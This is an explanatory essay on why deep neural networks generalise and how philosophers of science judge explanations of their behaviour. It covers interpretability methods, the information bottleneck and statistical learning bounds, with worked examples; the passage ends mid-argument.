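# Why deep networks generalise, and what counts as an explanation of what they do

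## What has to be explained: a network that is right on inputs it never saw

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph, and returns another, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Deep networks, which have many layers of calculation between input and output, recognise images, predict the shapes of proteins and write text and computer code. Engineers choose the form of the function and a procedure that uses examples to adjust its numbers, but nobody writes down the rules for doing these tasks. The resulting function is often right on inputs that were not among the examples, and researchers do not agree on why.

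The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The numbers the units pass on for a particular input are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

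Training needs an architecture (which units feed which), a dataset, a task and a learning rule; this is the list that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give for any deep learning system. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent. It starts from random weights, works out which small change to them would raise the loss fastest, and takes a step the other way:

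$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and η is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. There is still no unified scientific account of why the trained network works, which they attribute to complexity rather than a lack of access. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about network designers, who can watch the whole of training and may still not understand how the network learned.

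### Fitting the examples and being right elsewhere

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) describe a buyer at the Groningen market who has tasted some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness which others will be good. A rule's training error is the share of the tasted mangoes that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets the next one wrong. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A rule that fails on 2 per cent of the tasted mangoes and 10 per cent of the rest has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap doesn't make a rule good, because a rule that is wrong half the time on both tasted and untasted mangoes has no gap. The sense of generalisation that matters to the buyer is accuracy on the mangoes not yet tasted.

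The definition assumes that the next mango comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If the stall switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, a rule that relied on colour may fail, and the generalisation gap does not measure that risk. Inputs from a different source than the training data are called out-of-distribution.

A procedure interpolates if it fits its training data exactly, including any errors in the labels. Many different functions can fit the same data exactly. For example, the line y = x passes through the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) does too, because the added product is zero at each point. The three points therefore give no reason to prefer one function over the other. Between the points, the two functions stay close. At x = 0.5, the line gives 0.5 and the curve gives 0.875. Beyond the points they move apart, giving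 3 and 9 at x = 3, and 10 and 730 at x = 10.

A learning procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it end up with the line or with the curve. It may be a restriction, if the procedure can only produce straight lines, or a preference among functions it could produce. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates the preference with a polynomial that has a penalty on each coefficient, with larger penalties for higher powers of x. Suppose the penalty is the square of the coefficient, multiplied by 2 for x, 4 for x² and 8 for x³. The total penalty is then 2 for the line and 62 for the curve, which multiplies out to x³ − 3x² + 3x. A procedure that adds this penalty to its measure of error will favour the line, although it could have produced the curve.

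Something like a penalty on complexity appears in deep networks even when no one imposes one. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, found it surprising that gradient-based training seems to favour solutions that generalise well. This is more surprising because the same kinds of network can also fit randomly assigned labels. Wilson thinks the mystery is overstated and argues that decades-old theory already covers a flexible class of functions with a preference for simple ones. Their dispute is about what a training procedure tends to do, which is only one of the things people mean when they ask why a network is right.

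### Four questions

There are at least four:

1. Why does this training procedure tend to produce networks that generalise?
2. Why is this one trained network right on new inputs of the familiar kind?
3. Why does this network do what it does on a new kind of input?
4. Why did this network give this output on this input?

An answer about the training procedure must hold across many runs, whatever their random starting weights. The other questions concern one trained network and differ in which inputs an answer must cover: the whole training distribution, a distribution not sampled in training, or a single input.

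Philosophers have separated some of these problems before. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) distinguishes the problem of generalising from a training set to a test set from that of making a network's processing understandable, and concedes that its solution to the first may tell us little about the second. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* is more optimistic, arguing that understanding the learning process will most likely help us understand the predictions too, because the trained function is a direct product of that process.

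In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language network that Google had already trained on general text, and trained it further on a dataset called MNLI. Each item in MNLI is a pair of sentences, and the network must output whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a hundred copies this way, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

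On new MNLI items, all hundred networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. They also tended to make the same mistakes, and any two of them agreed on about 93 per cent of the items. A second test used sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts. For example, basic grammar is enough to see that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, one network scored 0 per cent and another 66.2, where guessing would give 50.

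All hundred networks had the same architecture, training data, learning rule and starting weights for BERT itself, so these alone cannot explain why one network failed on every swap while another got two thirds of them right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training procedure explains the variation, because the loss probably has many low points that a learner with a weak inductive bias is equally likely to reach. If so, we have good reason to expect the networks' results to vary, but we still cannot predict how well a given network will do.

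The random seed and the order of the examples are also facts about training, and once they are fixed, the outcome is more or less fixed too. But a record of every step in one run describes only one network, and we would still have to find which steps made the difference.

Success on familiar inputs also doesn't show that a network will be right on new ones. A network that outputs "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first can do well on MNLI if such pairs in MNLI are usually entailments. It will then fail on the swaps for the same reason. Explaining single outputs isn't enough either. "All the words overlap" may correctly explain both a wrong output about the doctor and the lawyer and a right output elsewhere, since "Finally she turned back to him" does entail "She turned to him". We can therefore have a true explanation of each output and still not know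 whether the network will be right on the next.

The difference between the networks was visible in their weights, though not in their MNLI scores. The loss can be treated as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, according to later work, the networks that coped with such sentences and those that relied on word overlap sit in separate basins of this landscape.

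The split is not limited to BERT or to natural language. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. As with the line and the curve, two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent on new strings of the same sort. On strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but do not nest properly, some networks followed one rule and some the other, and a small group used only the first symbol. Li and colleagues could often use a pattern inside a network to predict which rule it would follow, though that pattern did not always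 help to cause the behaviour.

### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the computation inside a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares it to reverse engineering, because researchers take the network apart, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a sentence being in French. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, where activations further along the direction represent more of the property. Single units are poor candidates for features because one unit commonly responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

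A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, its discoverers claim, carries out a particular task. They also claim that the rest of the network can largely be left out of an explanation of that task.

Ablation tests whether a component matters. The researcher removes the component or fixes its value, then checks how the output changes. A large drop in accuracy shows that the network relied on the component, but not what the component does.

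Activation patching is more selective, since it replaces an internal value with its value on another input. A researcher might run a language model on "the capital of France is", replace the activations at one place in the network with those from "the capital of Italy is", and see whether the output changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that place carries information about which country the prompt names. The test does not detect what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

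A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They hypothesise that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is possible if only a few features are active at a time. They hope each feature on the list will correspond to one recognisable property. The method assumes that features are sparse and lie along straight directions, so its output is weak evidence for either assumption.

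Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often claim to explain generalisation itself. Sharkey and colleagues define the field as the study of the mechanisms underlying generalisation. They want to know how a model solved a whole class of problems, whereas an older line of interpretability research examined why a model made one particular decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the question as "why does the network generalise in this specific way?" On their view, a network generalises when it uses regularities in its training data to handle data it has not seen. Structure forms inside the network as it learns to do this, and they think a good explanation reveals that structure.

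The words "in this specific way" refer to how one trained network succeeds and fails. An explanation of this kind could show that one of the bracket networks applies the nesting rule. It would not explain why training led to that rule when the counting rule fitted just as well. It would also be unclear how far the finding extends to other networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when two models share a mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues would like to connect interpretability with theories of why networks generalise, which they expect could help researchers decide where to divide a network into parts. They judged that no such theory had yet produced anything interpretability researchers could easily use.

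Even for a single network on familiar inputs, a true account of its workings may not explain why it generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that some networks have memorised answers or run on a bag of faulty heuristics, and that a true account of how they work need not be an interesting explanation of generalisation. Imagine a network that has stored a thousand sums with their answers, and a researcher who has traced every step by which it retrieves them. The account might be complete, and every intervention might confirm it, but it could not explain success on new sums, because the network would have no such success. The word-overlap network is a harder case because it does succeed on new MNLI items. Its internal workings are part of the reason, but the other part is how the sentences in MNLI happen to pair up, which examining the network would not reveal. When does an account of a network's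 workings explain its success on inputs it never saw, and when does it only describe those workings?

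## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim wrote in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that science aims to answer the question "why?" as well as "what?". Philosophers have argued ever since about what turns a description into an explanation, and Räz notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) that none of their theories is universally accepted. The main theories also differ on what counts as an explanation of a neural network, even a very simple one.

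Suppose a network sorts photographs by whether they show a cow. In a sample of 1,000 photographs, 500 show a cow, and 450 of these also show grass. Of the 500 without a cow, 50 show grass. The network outputs "cow" when there is grass and "no cow" when there isn't, so it is right on 900 of the 1,000. We can expect it to be right on about 90 per cent of new photographs from the same source, but it will miss any cow photographed without grass, such as one on a beach.

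The output "cow" for an empty meadow and the 90 per cent are different things to explain. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. Räz proposes to sort explanations in machine learning by both, so explaining one output by the trained weights is a different type of explanation from explaining all of a network's outputs by its weights and training procedure.

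### Five accounts and one cow detector

For Hempel and Oppenheim, an explanation is a sound deductive argument with at least one general law among its premises. We could explain the output for the meadow by saying that this network outputs "cow" for every photograph with grass, and that this photograph has grass. But it is unclear whether the first premise is a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald, which might be true by coincidence. The premise about grass is not a coincidence, because the fixed weights guarantee it even for photographs that nobody has taken. However, it concerns a single network, and we do not usually call a statement about one object a general law. We could also derive the output from the pixel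 values, the weights and the rules of arithmetic, which would give a sound argument that does not mention grass.

Regularities can also be explained by deducing them from laws and particular facts. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) gives the example of Galileo's law of free fall, which follows from the laws of mechanics and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth. By this standard, a theorem implying that networks trained in a certain way are usually right on new inputs would explain why they generalise, even if nobody looked inside one.

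However, a derivation can include irrelevant premises. We can derive the network's output from the true generalisation that it outputs "cow" for every photograph with grass taken on a Tuesday, even though the day is irrelevant. Wesley Salmon's example was a man who takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant, which we can derive from the true generalisation that men who take the pills never do. In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), Salmon required that the explanans change the probability of the explanandum. The network outputs "cow" for 90 per cent of photographs with cows and only 50 per cent of all photographs, but among photographs with grass it outputs "cow" every time, with or without a cow. In Salmon's terms, the grass screens off the cow, because once we know about the grass, knowing about the cow doesn't change the probability of the output. Statistical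 relevance therefore correctly picks out the grass. It would fail to do so if a strip of sky appeared in exactly the photographs that contain grass, because the sky would then be just as statistically relevant.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can test such answers by intervening. For example, a network's output might stay the same when we paint out the sky in a photograph but change when we replace the grass with sand. To show that the output depends on the grass, the change must affect the output only through the grass, which is hard to arrange. If we cut out the grass and left a black hole, the output might change because the network had never processed a picture with a hole in it. Woodward's test also applies to the training data. If the training photographs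 had come from beaches, the network would presumably have learned to use something else, so the choice of photographs is one of the causes of what it does.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. By their standard, replacing the grass with sand shows that there is a mechanism, but an explanation would also have to identify the units that respond to green and those that respond to thin upright edges, and show how later layers combine their responses to produce the output "cow".

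Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), judges an explanation by the system of arguments it belongs to. The best system derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. A description of the grass circuit applies to one network. The claim that networks learn any easy cue that goes with a label in training applies to both the cow network and the network that relied on word overlap. Kitcher would prefer this broader claim, provided it is strict enough to rule something out. It is not very strict, because McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT all had the same cue available in training, but some relied on it much less than others.

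The accounts differ most in how they explain the 90 per cent. As with word overlap in MNLI, the network succeeds partly because of its data, in which grass and cows appear together in nine photographs out of ten. Salmon's partition and Woodward's list of causes both include that fact, but a complete description of the mechanism inside the network leaves it out. A mechanistic explanation of the network's success must therefore either extend the mechanism to include the source of the photographs or add a fact that is not part of the mechanism.

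### Explanation as compression without loss

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, returns to Salmon's model. In that model an explanation divides the cases into cells, and the division is homogeneous if no further relevant factor would split any cell. Räz proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, which statisticians had studied for their own purposes. A summary T of an input X is sufficient for a label Y if it preserves every probability:

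$$P(Y \mid X = x) = P(Y \mid T = t(x))$$

The summary is minimal if it also merges every pair of inputs that it can merge without breaking this equation. For example, if the time of day has no bearing on whether a photograph shows a cow, a minimal summary treats noon and dusk alike. This compresses the input without losing anything that bears on the label. An explanation of this kind is non-causal because it identifies which differences between inputs matter for the label, without claiming what produces what.

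The cow network's compression is lossy. It sorts photographs into two cells, one in which 90 per cent show a cow and one in which 10 per cent do. The animal's outline would split both cells further, but the network discards that information.

Räz connects the theorem to deep learning through the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and others developed for finding summaries that may lose something. It looks for the T that minimises

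$$I(X;T) - \beta \, I(T;Y)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. In the cow sample, half the photographs show a cow, so our uncertainty about the label is one bit, and knowing about the grass removes 0.53 bits. The first term penalises information the summary retains about the input, and the second rewards information it retains about the label. A larger β gives the second term more weight.

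Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that training compresses a network's information about its input, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require it. They trained small networks on an artificial task with 12 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 4,096 combinations. Each unit applied the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 bins and measured how much information each layer held about the input and about the label during training. Both rose quickly at first, and then information about the input fell over a much longer phase. They attributed this second phase to the randomness of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small sample of the data, and argued that the compression made the networks generalise.

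Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested each part of this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with the function most practical networks used, which turns negative sums into zero. They attribute the compression in tanh networks to weights growing during training, which pushes units towards −1 or 1, so that many different activations fall into the outermost bins. As long as all 4,096 inputs produce different activations, the exact activations still carry the full 12 bits about the input, and the apparent loss comes only from the binning. Tanh networks also compressed when every step used the whole dataset, so randomness in the training steps was not responsible. In simple linear networks, for which they could calculate both the information and the error on new inputs, they found that compression and generalisation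 could each occur without the other.

One part of the idea survived. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks inputs in which some components were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those components, though while fitting the data and not in a later phase. Räz's theorem also survives, because it is a mathematical result that does not depend on how any network trains. But the claim that trained networks come close to a minimal sufficient statistic, and generalise for that reason, has lost most of its support. Without such a claim, the theorem describes an ideal summary of the data, and we can learn little about networks from it.

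### Studying a network as biologists study an organism

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook start from the mechanists' view of explanation. They find methods that explain one decision at a time too limited. LIME, for instance, approximates a classifier with a simple linear model to show which properties of an input mattered to a particular classification, but many such results do not add up to an account of the whole system. Kästner and Crook recommend studying a complex network the way life scientists study an organism. Researchers decompose a capacity into simpler ones, localise each in some part of the system, and then recompose the system to check that the parts together produce the capacity.

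Their example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated pictures that strongly activated each unit in the early layers and sorted the units into families by what they responded to. One family responded to curves. The researchers traced its connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors feed units for short lines, which feed the units for curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights.

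A rival hypothesis was that the units responded to a limited set of curved objects rather than to curves in general. The researchers tested this with artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account, and its responses were very similar to those of the original. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit well enough to build one that behaves like it, but weaker evidence that the two compute their answers in the same way. The account also covers only how the network detects curves, which is far from explaining how it identifies what is in a picture.

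In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers in the field too often set the study of mechanisms against the study of behaviour. There is good reason to look beyond behaviour, since networks that do equally well at a task can use different algorithms, as the bracket networks did. But Williams and colleagues argue that the search for a mechanism begins with a behaviour that needs explaining, and that further behaviour then constrains which mechanisms are plausible. That evidence should include carefully designed tests of edge cases and breakdowns as well as benchmark scores. For the cow network, photographs of a green carpet and of a dried-out brown pasture would help to distinguish a grass detector from a detector of anything green. Researchers could run that test before examining the network's internals, and without it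 they might mislabel the circuit.

The carpet also illustrates a distinction that Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of mind, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what the vehicle represents. Interpretability researchers call both "features". We could identify the vehicle exactly and still be wrong about whether its content is grass or greenness.

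Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations into different numbers of features, and researchers often treat this as a fault in the method because they assume there is one true list of features. Biologists treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step when they study one mechanism and as the product of ion channels when they study another, and neither level is the only correct one. On this view, we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

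### What makes a mechanistic explanation valid, and what makes it good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more demanding. They say that a generalising network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. To be explanatorily faithful, its intermediate steps must also match the network's activations layer by layer. A rule that outputs "cow" for grass is behaviourally faithful to a network that does the same, but researchers would have to examine the network's activations to establish whether the rule is explanatorily faithful.

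They define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on its explanations:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network and not the software around it. If a phone app crops each photograph before the network receives it, the cropping falls outside the explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede, this limits what the field can say about products that combine a network with tools, searches or other networks.
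- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network. A rule of thumb that helps people to predict the outputs does not meet this condition if nothing inside corresponds to it.
- Causal-mechanistic: it follows the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with citing a correlation, as when we explain ice cream sales by temperature. They also contrast it with citing a purpose, as when we say that the heart is for pumping blood, and with citing a general law.
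- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could refute. "The network uses grass" predicts a wrong output for a cow on sand.

They intend this to define the field of mechanistic interpretability, and do not claim that other explanations are worthless. The definition excludes Räz's statistical explanation and the kind of theorem Hempel would welcome.

Several valid explanations can compete. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied networks on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. To choose between rival explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list properties that they argue make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these properties from Bayesian theories of explanation, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel.

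| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data already in hand |
| Precision | How narrow a range of outcomes it allows |
| Prior | How probable it is given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness | The part of its accuracy that comes from predicting each observation separately |
| Co-explanation | The part of its accuracy that comes from connecting observations |
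| Power and unification | The corresponding two parts of its precision |
| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities, few bits, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made |
| Falsifiability | Testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small change would improve it |
| Nomologicity | Appeal to general laws or principles |

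They give most of these a formula, which makes it possible to check whether the formula captures the idea. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score on

$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where Acc is its accuracy and k its complexity. Suppose that the grass explanation gets a few outputs wrong, and a researcher adds "unless there is a fence". If the exception takes 20 bits to state and improves the fit by only 5, the score falls by 15 and we should leave it out. This seems right, since piling up exceptions is exactly how a bad theory survives.

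Co-explanation works less well. Its formula compares the probability that the explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities that it gives to each:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

The explanation "the network outputs 'cow' exactly when there is grass" makes every output certain, so both probabilities are 1 and the co-explanation is zero. A vaguer explanation, that the network uses either grass or outlines and we do not know which, would have higher co-explanation. The definite explanation still has higher total accuracy, so more co-explanation is not always better.

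Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list to current methods and find that circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification and general principles. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time, with no law about which circuits to expect in a network or how they relate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that the field will catalogue features as a naturalist might name beetles without learning how they evolved. They give a higher rating to a method that turns an explanation into a proven guarantee about the network's accuracy and measures simplicity by the length of the proof. The choice of measure matters because an explanation with few entities may take many bits to write down, and they regard the right measure for interpretability as an open question.

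### Whether anyone has to understand it

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation must be both ontic and intelligible. The best argument for requiring only truth is that people find false explanations easy to believe. A salesman's false claim that the cow network recognises horns and legs would be easier to grasp than any circuit diagram, and it would fit 900 photographs out of 1,000. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite explanations of real networks that seemed plausible but had nothing to do with what was happening inside them. Intelligibility also varies from person to person, and it would be strange if a circuit diagram began to explain a network only when someone learned to read it. Räz considers both radical dependence on the audience and departure from the facts to be threats to the objectivity of explanations, and thinks that neither is wholly avoidable.

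A network's weights support the view that an explanation must be intelligible. A full list of them is accurate, is enough to calculate every output step by causal step, and even seems to meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions. Yet researchers who have the list still do not understand the network. An explanation must therefore leave something out, and what to leave out depends on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on how much precision the interpreter's purpose requires. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its outputs.

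Humans may not always be able to get the explanations they need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it and no human could grasp it, even with help. They call the hope that such concepts are rare or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its weak form, humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these, and in its strong form, all of it. They present the principle as a conjecture on which the whole field depends and offer no argument that it is true. Kästner and Crook do argue for it, on the grounds that biologists have repeatedly formed new concepts for unfamiliar systems, and that a network is easier to study than a brain because researchers can record everything in it and repeat any experiment. This is some reason for optimism, but the history of biology mostly records the concepts that people managed to form and contains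 little about any they could not.

The argument from the weights shows that an explanation has to separate what makes a difference from what does not, but not that a human must be able to follow it. A rule with a million clauses might be far shorter than the list of weights and correct about which properties of the input matter. It would be odd to say that such a rule explained nothing, even though no engineer could hold it in mind and only a computer could check it. Researchers still have good reason to want intelligible explanations, because what people can do with an explanation depends on whether they understand it.

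### Whether an explanation without causes can be complete

The case against non-causal explanation rests on examples in which the statistics or the deduction is sound but the explanation is plainly wrong. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Mechanists and interventionists account for this by pointing out that changing the height would change the shadow, but not the other way round. The information bottleneck is an example from deep learning. Compression and generalisation appeared together in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks, which suggested that one explained the other. Saxe and colleagues looked beyond this correlation and found that each could occur without the other.

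Räz answers that some explanations are mathematical, structural or statistical, and cite no causes. For example, counting explains why no network that uses only the presence of grass can do better than 90 per cent on the sample of cow photographs. Among the 500 photographs with grass, the best it can do is always output "cow", which is right 450 times. Among the other 500, the best it can do is never output "cow", which is also right 450 times. The ceiling is therefore 900 out of 1,000 for any architecture, weights or length of training. Tracing the computation in one such network would add nothing to this explanation, and might hide the fact that the network's details make no difference.

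This explanation still meets the demand behind Woodward's account, because it shows what would have been different under other conditions. If only 25 of the cow photographs had lacked grass, and only 25 of the others had contained it, the ceiling would have been 95 per cent. Woodward allowed that some explanations rely on a dependence that no intervention could test, such as the way the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space.

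A non-causal explanation can therefore be complete when the fact it explains holds whatever the causes are. It cannot explain why this particular network reached the ceiling rather than staying at 60 per cent, or why it came to use grass rather than the outline of the animal in the same photographs. Those questions are about what happened in training, and a proof that covers every possible network applies equally to the network that training produced and to the others it could have produced.

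## Explaining generalisation by statistical bounds

We can sometimes use statistical learning theory to prove that a network will be right on most new inputs, without looking inside it. The proof gives a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the true error that holds with a stated probability over the draw of the training data. By Hempel's standard, such bounds can explain a network's success.

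### Few functions and many examples

A mango buyer might have 1,000 worthless rules for telling good mangoes from bad, each of which is right half the time by luck. On ten mangoes, each rule has one chance in 1,024 of being right every time, so about one of the thousand should have a perfect record. That rule would have a training error of zero but a true error of 50 per cent. On a hundred mangoes, the chance that any rule has a perfect record is negligible. A low training error is therefore good evidence of a low true error when there are few rules to choose from and many mangoes to test them on.

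Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this exact. Take one rule, fixed before anyone tastes the mangoes. The probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where n is the number of mangoes. With M rules, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most M times as large. If we set that probability to δ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule h satisfies

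$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R(h) is the true error and R̂(h) the training error. For 1,000 rules, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.01, so the true error is at most about one percentage point above the training error. The limit covers all the rules at once, so it holds however the buyer chose among them. Theorists call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence.

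A network can compute too many functions for M to be useful. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced M with a measure of capacity, the largest number of inputs to which the class of functions can give every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. If we plot mangoes by colour and softness, a straight line can separate good from bad for some set of three mangoes however we label them, but not for any set of four, so straight lines have a capacity of three. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the central theorem is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

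Capacity is a property of a whole class of functions. The curves sin(αx) have infinite capacity even though α is their only adjustable number, while a short list of functions has low capacity however complicated each one is. The classical explanation is therefore that a network generalises because training was restricted to a low-capacity class, even if the function it produced is not simple. The class must also contain a good function, or the training error will be high. Textbooks therefore drew the true error as a U-shaped curve, which falls as the class grows large enough to capture the pattern and rises as it grows large enough to capture noise.

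These bounds cover only inputs from the training distribution, so they would apply equally to the copies of BERT that failed on sentences with swapped subjects and objects and to those that handled them well.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the classical explanation by training networks on labels that had no relation to the images. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. The results below are for networks without explicit regularisation, which is anything engineers add to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

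| Network | Weights | True labels: training / new images | Random labels: training / new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.4 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

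Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on new images. Using random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor, and the networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20 per cent accuracy on the training images and 0.11 per cent on new ones.

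A uniform bound for one of these architectures has to cover every function the network could compute. One of those functions has no training errors on the randomly labelled images and is wrong on about 90 per cent of new ones, so the bound on the gap can't be below about 90 percentage points. The same bound would apply to the network trained on true labels, whose actual gap was about 14 points.

In the experiment, the ordinary training procedure found functions that fit random labels, so we can't argue that the architecture allows such functions but training never finds them. Bounds based on uniform stability also can't explain why the network generalises with true labels but not with random ones. Uniform stability measures how much a procedure's result can change when we replace one example, and it doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same in both cases.

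Regularisation did not explain why the networks generalised. It raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new images from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, which is a useful gain, but the network did well without it. The gain on ImageNet was larger, from 59.80 to 77.84 per cent, though even without regularisation accuracy was far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular function that training found. A network that fits true labels might, for instance, have smaller weights than one that fits random labels. Much of the research that followed looked for such a quantity and applied uniform convergence to the networks for which it was small.

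### A dataset and its twin

Researchers had tried replacing the number of weights in their formulas with measures of the weights' size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that these measures grow with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and compared two leading bounds with the error on new digits. The error fell roughly as the number of training examples to the power −0.43, while the bounds rose at least as fast as that number to the power 0.68. Sixteen times as much data would thus cut the error to less than a third and make the bounds more than six times as large. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples, but a bound that explains generalisation should not grow with more data while the error falls.

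They then argued that uniform convergence itself was the problem, using a classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Each input has a few coordinates that indicate its label and many that contain only random noise. Training adds the inputs with positive labels and subtracts those with negative labels, so the weights contain both the useful signal and the noise from every training example.

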